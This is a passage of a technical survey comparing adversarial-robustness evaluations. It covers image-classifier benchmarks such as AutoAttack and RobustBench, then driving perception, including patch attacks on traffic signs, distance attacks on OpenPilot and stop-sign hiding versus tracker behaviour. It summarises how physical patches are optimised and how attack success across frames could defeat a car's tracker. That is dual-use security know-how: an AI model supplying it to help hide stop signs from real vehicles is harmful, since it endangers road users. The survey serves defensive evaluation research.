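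Such defences belong in an open class, where developers may use any network and any data but must declare both, along with the total computation. The open class would show how robust a system can be today, and the common class how much a particular idea contributes. Readers should not compare scores across the two.

Results for both classes should include how long a defence takes to classify an image on a stated graphics card. Otherwise a randomised defence could improve its score by taking a vote over hundreds of runs, and the results wouldn't show the extra computing time.

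### A fixed attack, then a tailored one

A unified evaluation would first test every defence against the same fixed attacks, which would expose most inflated scores of the kind Croce and Hein found in 2020. AutoAttack is the obvious starting point because so many results already exist for it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends choosing attacks with AttackBench.

Scionis and colleagues let a program choose the combination of attacks. Starting with none, it repeatedly adds or extends the attack that brings the largest improvement per extra pass, measured over 17 networks. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per picture, so a group with little money can run the 4,000-pass version and extend it later.

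On 13 networks that the program had not used, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞, where the differences were less than one point of attack optimality. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it measures attacks against the smallest changes found by the method's own pool. AutoAttack also works at only one budget at a time, so its curve was drawn with straight lines through ten points. Still, the new method lets evaluators adjust the size of the test and the computation it needs, which AutoAttack does not. At 12,000 passes per picture, the full CIFAR-10 test set takes 120 million passes for each norm.

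A quick check beforehand could save some of this computation. A network that fails under FGSM is already known to be weak, though passing such a check proves very little. Talluri proposes a more ambitious version in *AUTO-ART*, an unreviewed single-author preprint from April 2026. It calculates two quantities before any computationally intensive attack starts, and changes the choice of attacks if those quantities look suspicious.

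One of them, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, uses the values in the network's last hidden layer. It compares the average distance between the centres of different classes with the average distance of pictures from their own class centre:

RDI = (distance between classes − distance within classes) / distance between classes.

On ten networks from RobustBench, this index produced nearly the same order as AutoAttack. It swapped three pairs of neighbours, including the top two, whose accuracies differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points. The index can therefore separate strong networks from weak ones within this group, but it can't reliably order networks with similar accuracies. All ten came from a ranking of robust models, and Talluri reports no test on an ordinary network, which may also separate the classes well on clean pictures and still have no robustness.

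The other quantity is meant to detect masked gradients. As printed, it is the average length of the loss gradient, and a value above 0.1 counts as a warning. This seems backwards for the most familiar kind of masking, in which the gradient vanishes. In the earlier three-class example, the test would pass the masked network, whose slope is about 10⁻⁸³, and flag the unmasked one, whose slope is about 6. The full check also compares white-box with black-box attacks and tests how noise affects the gradient, and it reports masking only if at least two of the three tests give a warning. Unless the code differs from the formula, a network with vanishing gradients would be flagged only if both of the other tests gave warnings.

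Talluri reports detecting 11 of 12 known cases of masking (92%), but chose the threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 cases and calibrated the index's thresholds on the same ten networks. Talluri acknowledges that these thresholds may not suit other data or networks. One of the two flagged networks comes from Wong and colleagues' fast training method. That method was already in RobustBench in 2021, when AutoAttack's warning applied only to Xiao and colleagues' defence, so the new warning may be a false alarm.

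Some of the other figures are inconsistent. A full AutoAttack run takes 360 seconds according to the text, but 1,080 to 5,420 according to a table. The abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness across norms as 23.5 points, but in the body that figure is the drop from the ℓ∞ score to the worst case, and the gap is 11.2. A screen like this could reasonably be used to decide which entries to examine first, but it should not be used to score an entry or excuse it from the full test until another group has checked the screen on new networks and data.

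The second stage would consist of paid adaptive attacks. When volunteers choose their targets, a defence can keep a high score because nobody was interested in attacking it. Experts independent of the developers should therefore spend the same amount of time and computation on each defence, and be paid whether or not they break it. They should also record accuracy against hours of work. If accuracy is still falling when the funding runs out, readers should place little trust in the final score.

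This is probably the most expensive part of the protocol, because experts can spend days or weeks on one unfamiliar defence. Organisers could limit it to the leading entries in each class, any entry with a warning, and a random sample of the rest. Language-model agents could make the first attempt, since they already break some defences for a few dollars, and experts could begin where the agents failed.

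On the benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, the defences average 85.8% accuracy when an agent returns every picture unchanged, so an agent that lowers the average to 80% has achieved little. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting each defence's remaining accuracy in sorted order, which shows whether an agent broke a few defences completely or weakened many slightly.

### Records and corrections

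A unified evaluation should require developers to release their code, trained weights, and instructions for preparing input images. RobustBench accepts entries whose weights stay private, which protects commercial work but prevents outsiders from trying their own white-box attacks. A unified evaluation could list these entries separately. Storage is not an obstacle, since RobustBench's public networks took up about 24 gigabytes in 2021, on a storage plan that cost two dollars a month.

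The organisers should also publish the altered pictures so that anyone can check a claimed success. For a deterministic network, this means measuring the change to the picture and running the network once. For a randomised defence, the run has to be repeated as many times as the scoring rule requires. At one byte per colour value, the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes about 31 megabytes, and 5,000 ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels take about 750 megabytes.

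Most corrections would then be simple. If somebody submits an altered picture, the organisers check that it stays within the budget and fools the network, then lower the score. They don't have to trust or understand the attack. A score may also need to rise, for instance if an attack that lowered it turns out to have exceeded the budget. If an attack succeeds on a picture that has a certificate for the same threat model, either the proof or the test contains an error, and the organisers should withdraw both results until somebody finds it.

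Old scores should stay visible, with their dates and test versions, because other papers will have cited them. When a stronger fixed attack replaces the current one, the organisers have to rerun every entry, or new defences will face a harder test than old ones. Croce and colleagues timed the test on four networks, and it took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours for each. At those rates, the 186 entries in RobustBench's four norm-based rankings would need roughly 300 to 2,800 hours on a graphics card of the same generation, which a university group could manage about once a year.

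### Tuning a defence to the test

The most serious objection to a fixed protocol is that developers will tune their defences to it. Once they know the attacks, the images and the budget, a high score may show only that they tuned for that test. Croce and colleagues warn that new attacks may likewise overfit to two popular defences, because so many papers test on them. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best two attacks in one ranking differed by only 0.03 points.

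Tuning to the attacks is the easiest kind of tuning to deal with. A network that gives the right answer for every change within the budget is robust by definition, even if its developer designed it only to withstand AutoAttack. This tuning is a problem only when a defence blocks those particular attacks but adversarial examples remain. An adaptive attacker looks for these remaining examples, so a well-funded second stage should catch many such cases, though not all.

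Rotating the fixed attacks also helps, though less. If the organisers draw them each year from a public pool, a developer can prepare for the whole pool. If they keep some secret, developers cannot prepare as easily, but outsiders cannot check the results until the organisers publish the attacks. Publishing them one round later seems a fair compromise. Keeping the test images secret likewise makes it harder to tune a defence to them, as long as each developer can submit only a few times.

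Neither remedy does much about tuning to the threat model. Adversarial training at 8/255 prepares a network for exactly the changes that the main CIFAR-10 ranking allows, and even the best adaptive attacker must stay within them. The ℓ2 network in the first table would score excellently on any fair ℓ2 test, yet its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack is only 7.57%. To expose such tuning, the organisers would have to test some kinds of change that they announce only after entries close. They would have to report those results separately, because no developer promised to resist these changes.

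Even this has limits, because the organisers can only choose changes that somebody has thought of. In *MultiRobustBench*, attacks that distort shapes were generally the hardest to resist, and the best defence had a competitiveness ratio of only 38.48 against one of them. If the benchmark used that attack every year, developers would train against it and the score would probably rise, but the higher score would be little evidence that their networks could resist an unfamiliar attack.

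## How does the comparison change on driving perception tasks?

A car's camera can be exposed to attacks that few developers of CIFAR-10 defences have trained against. An attacker who cannot reach the car's software has to alter something on the road, such as a sign or the back of a lorry, and the alteration has to keep working while the car approaches. Driving networks also have different tasks, such as finding objects in a large image, estimating distances or choosing a steering angle, and some attacks and defences designed for classifiers do not apply to these tasks.

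Researchers have compared defences for driving perception tasks much less often. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list ten earlier surveys of adversarial defences and mark only one as covering object detection. Their table of physical attacks has 14 entries for traffic signs and one for a steering network. The traffic sign attacks use patches, stickers, printed images or light.

### Boxes, distances and angles

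An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Evaluators count a box as correct if it has the right class and overlaps enough with the true box. They measure the overlap as intersection over union,

IoU = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one box),

and often require at least 0.5. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, AP@0.5 is the same area with a required overlap of 0.5, and mAP is the mean over classes.

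Suppose a set of pictures contains four stop signs and the detector returns five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Precision is 1 when the detector has found one sign, 1 when it has found two, and 3/4 when it has found three. It never finds the fourth, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 69%.

AP here depends only on the order of the boxes, so an attack can succeed without lowering it. If a patch halves the confidence of every box, the order and the AP stay the same, but a car that ignores boxes below a fixed confidence may overlook all four signs. A test for driving should therefore also report either recall or the share of objects missed, at the confidence threshold the car would use.

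A network that predicts a distance or an angle has no classes, so the evaluator must decide how large an error counts as a successful attack. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) attacked steering both as classification, with the angles sorted into left, straight and right, and as regression on the exact angle, where it measured the damage by the mean squared error.

Only part of AutoAttack's standard test applies to networks that predict a steering angle. Its first attack and Square Attack could use the steering error as their loss. The other two attacks cannot be used, because the DLR loss needs at least three class scores and FAB needs a boundary between classes.

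### One patch for many viewpoints

A patch attack may use any colours inside a small region but changes nothing outside it. In a picture of 416 by 416 pixels, a patch of 42 by 42 covers about 1% of the area. If the attacker moves each of the patch's 5,292 colour values by half the full range, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 36, whereas the usual ℓ2 budget on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures is 0.5. A certificate for small norm balls therefore does not cover a change of this size.

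The attacker does not know the exact distance, angle or light in which the camera will see the patch, and so optimises it for many conditions at once. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, write the aim as

δ* = argmin over δ of E₍ₓ,ₜ₎[ L(f(A(x, δ, t)), y) ] + λ · TV(δ).

Here A places the patch δ on picture x after a random transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. In an attack that hides objects, L can be the detector's confidence in the object, so reducing L makes the detector miss it. TV measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and its weight λ controls how smooth the patch becomes. The averaging works as in expectation over transformation, but the randomness comes from the viewing conditions instead of the defence.

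### Steering networks

In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested five attacks and four defences on three CNNs that predict a steering angle between −1 and 1 from a single image. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the prediction by more than 0.3, about three times the networks' typical error.

Four of the attacks succeeded on at least 91% of pictures on every network. The fifth, an iterative form of FGSM, succeeded on 16% to 59%. The attacks had different limits, so these rates do not show that the fifth method is worse. The FGSM variant took five steps with ε set to 0.01, while one of the others could change each colour value by up to 0.3. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's formulas, a limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255.

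Alterations made on one network and tried on another succeeded about 4% of the time on average, though one combination reached 30%. Deng and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should keep their networks secret. The study covered only three networks and no attacks that query the target, so it is weak evidence for relying on secrecy.

Some defences were excluded before testing. Random rotation can be used in image classification, because a rotated cat is still a cat, but rotating an image of the road changes the correct steering angle. Among the remaining defences, adversarial training lowered the success rate of the FGSM variant on one network from 59.2% to 39.3%. The other four attacks still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time on every network.

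That result is much worse than what adversarial training achieves on CIFAR-10, probably partly because Deng and colleagues added a fixed set of altered images from one attack to the training data, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method keeps making new ones. The large perturbations also made the task harder.

Another defence, feature squeezing, compares the prediction for the original picture with the prediction for a simplified copy that has fewer colours or some smoothing. It raises an alarm if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, it caught nearly every attack but also flagged 40% of clean pictures. At 0.05, it caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean pictures. For a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, a 5% rate is still one false alarm per second on average.

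Deng and colleagues did not try to evade this detector because they considered a known evasion method, which needs 20 to 30 seconds for a single handwritten digit, too slow for a moving car. But two of their own attacks each use a pattern prepared in advance that works on nearly every picture, so an attacker could spend days on it. The fourth defence, which monitors the car's graphics processor for unusual load, missed these two attacks because adding a finished pattern takes almost no computation.

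### Patches on real traffic signs

Most early studies of adversarial patches used either photographs of a few printed patches or digital patches pasted into pictures without regard to perspective or light. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a more realistic digital benchmark from 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. They estimated the viewing angle and lighting for each sign, so that a program can draw any patch on it roughly as the camera would have seen it. The lighting step replaces the patch P with αP + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. To check the method, they photographed 11 real signs with and without a printed patch, each in four scenes with different lighting.

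In their main test, the attacker uses five photographs to design one patch for each type of sign, and tries to make the detector miss or mislabel the sign. Patch sizes are given in inches on the real sign instead of pixels. The table shows the percentage of signs that three detectors missed or mislabelled after ordinary training and after adversarial training on patches.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | Same, adv. trained | YOLOF | Same, adv. trained | DINO | Same, adv. trained |
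|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 3.1 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 10 × 10 in | 15.4 | 3.8 | 33.7 | 22.5 | 32.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 × 20 in | 22.4 | 6.1 | 42.7 | 27.1 | 35.4 | 1.2 |
| Two of 10 × 20 in | 50.0 | 13.9 | 72.8 | 57.7 | 62.8 | 3.6 |

The smallest patch did limited damage to the ordinary detectors and almost none to the adversarially trained ones. In this test, adversarial training did not lower mAP on clean images, though the paper's conclusion mentions a drop of about five points. The largest patches were a serious problem for every detector except the adversarially trained DINO. Hingun and colleagues regard such patches as less of a threat because people would notice them, but a car may well pass before anybody removes one.

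After adversarial training, the DINO detector missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of signs with a small one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the patches. It may have learned that a patch usually means a sign, in which case an attacker could perhaps make it report signs that do not exist. Their experiments covered only hidden and mislabelled signs, so they did not test this possibility.

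They also compared these realistic patches with a simpler test, in which a program pastes a drawing of a patched sign onto random backgrounds. The next table shows the attack's percentage success rate on signs that the detector had found without the patch. The results are for a version of the benchmark with 11 groups of signs and the smallest patch.

| Detector | Pasted drawings | Realistic patches |
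|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9 | 5.1 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4 | 12.7 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6 | 0.1 |

The simple test exaggerated the effect of every attack by different amounts. It made the adversarially trained YOLOF look worse than an undefended DINO and about equal to an undefended Faster R-CNN, although YOLOF was clearly better than both on the realistic signs. Lighting accounted for much of the difference. Removing the lighting step lowered YOLOF's mAP under attack by another 17 points, while simplifying the perspective had a smaller effect.

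Hingun and colleagues were surprised by how well adversarial training did, so they designed a separate patch for each sign. This raised the attack's success rate to 16.0% on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, 28.2% on YOLOF and 2.7% on DINO. They describe these rates as an upper limit for all their threat models, but a better optimiser could exceed them, because accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

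### Distance estimates in a driver-assistance system

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested defences on the network in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai that people use on the road. The network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, among other things. The attacks altered only the part of each video frame that showed this vehicle. Chen and colleagues then compared the distance estimate with the one for the unaltered frame.

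Auto-PGD, the step rule that AutoAttack also uses, caused the largest errors. When the vehicle was within 20 metres, Auto-PGD raised the distance estimate by 34.45 metres on average. CAP-Attack, which updates its patch from frame to frame, raised it by 29.62 metres, and FGSM raised it by 18.34 metres. Random Gaussian noise changed it by only 0.30 metres. Beyond 20 metres, the vehicle fills less of the image, and no attack caused a mean error above 8.5 metres.

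The table shows the mean error in metres with each defence. A positive error means that the vehicle seems farther away than before, and a negative error means that it seems closer. In the last column, Gaussian noise replaces Auto-PGD. The noise has almost no effect by itself, so this column shows roughly how much error the defence introduces when there is no attack.

| Defence | Extra time per picture | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | 60–80 m, noise only |
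|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 | 0.14 |
| Median blurring | about 20 ms | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 | −1.89 |
| Fewer colour levels | about 20 ms | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 | −2.57 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | about 20 ms | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 | −24.18 |
| Adversarial training, mixed attacks | none | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 | −43.04 |
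| Diffusion model (DiffPIR) | 1–2 s | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 | −5.27 |

The last three defences look about equally good at close range but differ a great deal farther away. Randomisation removed most of the error at close range, but beyond 40 metres it did more harm than the attack. Its errors were nearly the same under all four attacks, including the harmless noise, so the defence itself must cause most of them. If the starting distance is taken as the middle of each range, vehicles at 10, 30, 50 and 70 metres would appear at about 15, 30, 38 and 49 metres. The randomised network seems to push every estimate towards the middle distances. This helps against an attack that makes near vehicles look distant, but makes the estimates worse everywhere else.

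The error of −43.04 metres is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training improved the network at close range but worsened it at long range. But the same retrained network was off by less than 1.5 metres at 60 to 80 metres under Auto-PGD, FGSM and CAP-Attack, which are all stronger than random noise. A general weakness at long range should have shown up under those attacks too. The figure could come from a few extreme predictions or from a mistake, and somebody should repeat the measurement before relying on it.

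These averages also keep the sign of each error, so an overestimate of 20 metres in one frame and an underestimate of 20 in the next cancel out. The mean absolute error, or the share of frames with an error above some limit, would be more informative.

### Stop signs, and an attack weaker than noise

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained YOLOv8, a widely used detector, to find stop signs. They replaced CAP-Attack with RP2, an attack designed for physical objects. RP2 keeps its changes on the sign's surface, averages over views and lighting much as in the patch formula above, and adds a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The table shows recall in per cent.

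| Defence | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.06 | 61.04 | 89.34 | 83.77 |
| Median blurring | 89.86 | 75.00 | 94.80 | 83.56 |
| Fewer colour levels | 62.61 | 63.38 | 88.06 | 83.77 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 74.55 | 70.49 | 89.26 | 81.30 |
| Adversarial training, mixed attacks | 96.70 | 95.19 | 97.64 | 88.96 |
| Diffusion model (DiffPIR) | 97.99 | 93.98 | 99.26 | 89.95 |

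The undefended detector found only 63.06% of the signs under random noise but 89.34% under Auto-PGD. An attack that searches for the most damaging change should do at least as much damage as random noise if both have the same budget. Chen and colleagues think Auto-PGD has little effect when the detector has only one class to recognise. A smaller budget or an unsuitable loss could also explain the result, and they do not state the budgets. Whatever the reason, high recall in the Auto-PGD column is weak evidence of robustness.

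The paper also reports mAP for these tests, but its figures for adversarial training are inconsistent. Under Auto-PGD, the retrained detector has 99.09% precision and 97.64% recall, which imply an average precision of at least about 93% regardless of the order of the errors, yet the table gives 87.90%. Chen and colleagues may have used a stricter overlap rule for mAP. Recall is the safer basis for comparison, and it sometimes changes in the opposite direction from mAP. For example, contrastive learning, which trains the detector to represent two altered views of a picture similarly, raised mAP under FGSM from 72.65% to between 75% and 80%, while recall fell slightly.

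None of the attacks in either experiment took the defence into account. Even the tests of adversarial training seem to use pictures that Chen and colleagues had altered before they retrained the network, which is the fault Carlini found in DEEPSEC. For the mixed training, for example, they drew the training and test pictures from the same stored collection of attacked images.

One of the distance results supports this reading. A network retrained only on Gaussian noise had a mean error of 7.43 metres under Auto-PGD at close range, almost as low as the 5.84 metres from training on mixed attacks. Training on random noise prepares a network poorly for a white-box attack, but it would help against stored images, because the attacker tuned those images to the original weights and any retraining changes the weights. The drop in error from 34.45 to about 5 metres therefore shows how well the defences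 work against an attacker who does not know about them.

### Eleven defences against patches

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is much broader. It covers 13 patch attacks, 11 object detectors and 11 defences, nine of them without a proof. The attacks produced 94 types of patch, which Zheng and colleagues applied to 94,000 pictures from INRIA-Person, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The task is to find people, which a car also has to do, but the pictures are not footage from a moving vehicle, and the benchmark does not test the detection of signs or lanes or the estimation of distances.

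Most of the defences look for the patch and remove it before the image reaches the detector. The table gives the AP@0.5 for people under attacks designed to hide them, both as an average over the 11 detectors and as the lowest value for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Time per picture (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.74 | | |
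| NutNet | Generative model | 76.53 | 55.79 | 71 |
| PAD | Segmentation | 76.12 | 40.99 | 32,100 |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.94 | 46.93 | 459 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 | 832 |
| Adyolo | Trained patch detector | 63.12 | 26.59 | 62 |
| SAC | Segmentation | 60.88 | 20.62 | 44 |
| Jedi | Regions of high entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 | 3,419 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity in the network | 56.71 | 6.43 | 417 |
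| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.23 | 11.98 | 12,240 |

The first three are within 0.6 points of each other by mean AP, but NutNet leads by almost nine points on the lowest value. It is also more than 400 times as fast as PAD, which takes half a minute per picture. But NAPGuard had the highest mean on five of the 11 detectors, and on YOLOv7, NutNet left AP at 63.66%, slightly below the 65.14% without any defence.

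Some earlier papers judged patch defences by how accurately they locate the patch. Zheng and colleagues tested this by measuring the overlap between the region a defence removed and the true patch. NAPGuard located patches far better than any other method, but NutNet, which was average at locating them, allowed the fewest successful attacks. Against patches from the DM-NAP attack, NAPGuard's overlap was 35% and NutNet's was 13%, but AP was higher with NutNet (81.32%) than with NAPGuard (74.01%).

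Part of the reason may be that a defence can disable a patch by covering only part of it, but covering the person as well removes what the detector is looking for. The overlap score counts wrong pixels without distinguishing missed parts of the patch from covered parts of the person. PAD had this problem in physical trials, where it often mistook people for patches and did worse than several defences it had beaten on digital images.

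For those trials, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and took 540 pictures with a phone at three, six and nine metres, in five levels of light and from many angles. The attacks weakened with distance, as in Chen and colleagues' tests, and person AP rose from about 60% to 85%. Stronger light also weakened the attacks. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch directly. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers nine metres in about two thirds of a second, so these trials don't cover the longer distances at which a driver or a car would normally start to react.

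Patches that look like natural objects, such as a dog, are known to be difficult for defences. Zheng and colleagues found that most defences raised AP only slightly against them. They attribute this to unfamiliar data, whereas others had attributed it to a lack of fine detail in the patches. But the defences also had less AP to recover, because the two natural-looking kinds of patch left it above 71% without any defence, compared with 34% to 44% for three ordinary kinds. An ordinary attack called T-SEA was more effective against SAC than one of the natural-looking attacks, leaving AP at 48.79% compared with 73.47%.

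Training data matter here as much as they do for CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues retrained three of the defences on their larger collection of patches, and AP rose by an average of 15.09 points, including on two kinds of patch that they had left out of the training. A good part of that average comes from one result, SAC's rise from 4.17% to 71.29% on one of the unseen kinds. The median gain, calculated from their table, is about eight points. This is still far more than the gap between the top three defences in the benchmark, so their order could change if each developer trained on the same patches.

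### When the attacker knows about the patch defence

Zheng and colleagues also ran attacks adapted to each defence, and the defences ranked differently under these attacks than in the table. SAC failed badly, and a smoother patch easily evaded LGS, which looks for abrupt changes between pixels. NutNet's performance fell more than DIFFender's, while PAD was hardly affected.

They conclude that complex or random defences are relatively robust, because PAD's large segmentation network and DIFFender's diffusion model make it hard to compute useful gradients. But DiffPure's score in image classification dropped once evaluators had better gradients, and the same could happen to these defences. Their explanation for Zmask and Jedi is more convincing. These defences look for strong activity or high entropy, and a patch that avoids both is also much less effective. But neither defence did well against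 ordinary patches.

The benchmark includes two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, whose proofs assume a limited number and size of patches. With one T-SEA patch per picture on the detector YOLOv3, they reached 68.50% and 69.16% AP, compared with 87.42% for NutNet. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the uncertified defences perform better. But T-SEA does not use any information about NutNet, so a better attack could lower NutNet's score, and the table does not show how much of the certified defences' scores is guaranteed by their proofs.

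### Current practice with traffic signs

Many papers on traffic signs still use the older kind of test. *Improving Security-Sensitive Deep Learning Models through Adversarial Training and Hybrid Defense Mechanisms* (Wen, Danso and Danso, 2025) presents a defence that combines a form of TRADES with several steps at test time, including image reconstruction, random noise, a detector and a vote among networks. On the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains cropped images of signs in 43 classes, the defence's accuracy was 89.20% on clean images, 70.50% under FGSM and 57.80% under PGD. Under PGD, plain adversarial training reached 52.90% and TRADES 50.30%.

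A five-point lead could be real, but this test can't establish it. Reconstruction, random noise and detection are the components that most need testing with an adaptive attack, and the traffic-sign results include only FGSM and PGD. The same paper's CIFAR-10 comparison also seems to overstate robustness. It reports 65.41% accuracy under attack for plain adversarial training, while controlled tests by Pang and colleagues, Rice and colleagues, and Pan and Yao found between about 44% and 54% under AutoAttack.

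The clean accuracy is also a problem. Ordinary CNNs classify about 99% of these signs correctly, while a system with 89.20% accuracy misreads roughly one in nine even without an attack. Because GTSRB images are already cropped around the sign, Wen and colleagues did not test whether an attack can stop a car from detecting the sign.

### Which rankings carry over?

None of these papers tests the defences used by RobustBench's leading networks on a road task, so only whole families of defences can be compared. Adversarial training holds its ranking best. It worked well on realistic traffic signs when the detectors were trained on patches, and it adds no processing time while the car is driving. This result supports the method rather than any particular trained network. A network trained on changes of 8/255 has not been trained on patches, and the tests of several threat models on CIFAR-10 showed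 that training against one kind of change can give little protection against another.

None of these studies compares adversarial training with the best patch removers. Hingun and colleagues tested no other defence, and Zheng and colleagues left out ordinary adversarial training of the object detector. It is therefore unclear whether NutNet would beat an adversarially trained detector on the same signs, or whether the two would work better together.

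Diffusion models appear to rank higher at detecting stop signs than on CIFAR-10. DiffPIR had the highest recall on stop signs under three of the four attacks, whereas DiffPure ended up well behind the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. The difference is probably because DiffPIR has not yet been tested against the kind of attack that lowered DiffPure's score. DiffPIR would also be too slow for driving, at one to two seconds per picture.

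Defences that transform the input are more task-dependent than other defences. Random resizing reduces a classifier's accuracy only slightly, but it shifted OpenPilot's estimates for distant vehicles by more than 20 metres even without a serious attack. A high rank in classification is no reason to expect such a defence to work for estimating distances or steering angles, where the transformation can change the answer.

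## Does a network's robustness score predict whether the vehicle drives safely?

The tests described so far measure only errors in the network's output, such as a missed sign or a wrong distance. In a car, other software combines these outputs over time and plans the car's movements, so the effect of an error depends on that software, the car's speed and when the error occurs. Security researchers therefore distinguish component-level tests, which score one network, from system-level tests, which score the whole vehicle's behaviour. Many system-level tests are closed-loop, meaning that the network's outputs affect how the vehicle moves, which changes the network's next inputs.

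System-level tests are rare. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving AI, found them for only 16 of 63 attacks and defences. For camera-based object detection, the share was 7.4%. All nine defences in the survey were tested at component level, but its table marks none as tested at system level.

### From one frame to the brakes

Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign, and its camera takes 20 pictures a second. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds in each picture, and a tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object across successive pictures. The tracker often uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object will appear next and corrects the prediction when a new box arrives. The planner decides where to stop, and the controller works the brakes.

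Once the tracker has accepted a stop sign, it can predict the sign's position in a frame where the detector misses it, so the planner still has a sign to stop for. A miss also does no harm when the sign is too far away for the car to brake yet. But a miss can matter before the tracker has accepted the sign. The trackers used in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) need three or four detections in a row to start a track, so a miss at that stage restarts the count.

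The same software can make other errors worse. If an attack makes the detector report a nonexistent sign in four successive frames, the tracker may keep the sign for a while after the detections stop. Small errors in distance can also become large errors in speed. At 20 frames a second, a jump of one metre between two frames looks like a speed of 20 m/s unless the tracker smooths it. A wrong steering angle moves the car, so the next frame shows the road from an unusual position, where the network may do even worse. This feedback can also help, because a network that recovers will steer the car back.

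### Ten missed frames in a row

Consider a tracker that already has the sign and drops it only after R missed frames in a row. If an attack hides the sign in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the chance that it hides the sign in R given frames is

P = pᴿ.

For R = 10, an attack that succeeds on 80% of frames has about an 11% chance of succeeding on all 10 frames, and one that succeeds on 95% has about a 60% chance. The table also includes the settings that Wang, Luo and colleagues took from the driving systems Autoware and Apollo and from a research paper.

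| Tracker | Missed frames before it drops the sign | p = 80% | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| Apollo | 6 | 26% | 74% | 94% |
| The example | 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| Research tracker | 40 | 0.01% | 13% | 67% |

Equal gains on a component-level test can therefore have very different effects. Lowering p from 95% to 80% cuts the ten-frame figure by 49 points. Lowering p from 50% to 35% is also a 15-point gain per frame, but the ten-frame figure was already only about 0.1%.

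These figures are for one particular stretch of ten frames, but the attacker gets many such stretches as the car approaches. Over 30 frames, or a second and a half, the chance of at least one run of ten misses is about 49% at p = 80% and 98% at p = 95%. However, the car may detect the sign again after dropping it and still have room to stop.

The calculation also assumes that the tracker has already found the sign. If the tracker needs four detections in a row to do that, and the attack has p = 80% from the moment the sign comes into view, the tracker has only about a 3% chance of finding the sign within 30 frames. A long memory helps only if the attack is weak at some point during the approach.

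Real frames are not independent. At 25 mph (about 11 m/s), the car moves just over half a metre between frames, so successive frames show the sign at nearly the same distance and angle and in nearly the same light. If the attack works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. Suppose it succeeds on every frame in half of all approaches, perhaps because of the light, and on 60% of frames in the other half. The average success rate is still 80%, but the chance of ten misses in a row is now about 50% instead of 11%. In the extreme case, where the attack either works throughout an approach or fails throughout, that chance is 80%. If the average success rate is 95%, such clustering can raise the chance from 60% to at most 95%.

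Two defences may succeed on the same share of frames, but one may leave scattered misses and the other long runs of them. The car can cope much better with scattered misses, but a test that reports only the share of successful frames can't distinguish the two defences.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

Shen and colleagues built a test platform, PASS, and used it to test three published attacks that hide stop signs. The simulated car had a detector, a tracker, a planner and a controller. It approached the sign at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, for a total of 45 settings.

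Shen and colleagues found that attacks that hid a stop sign well from the detector mostly failed to make the car cross the stop line. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within ten metres, and RP2 and SIB hid it in every frame of their best 50-frame stretch at 10 mph. RP2 and SIB did not make the car cross the line in any of the 45 settings. ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph, the one speed at which the detector missed the sign long enough for the tracker to drop it. At higher speeds, the car had found the sign from farther away and still had it in memory.

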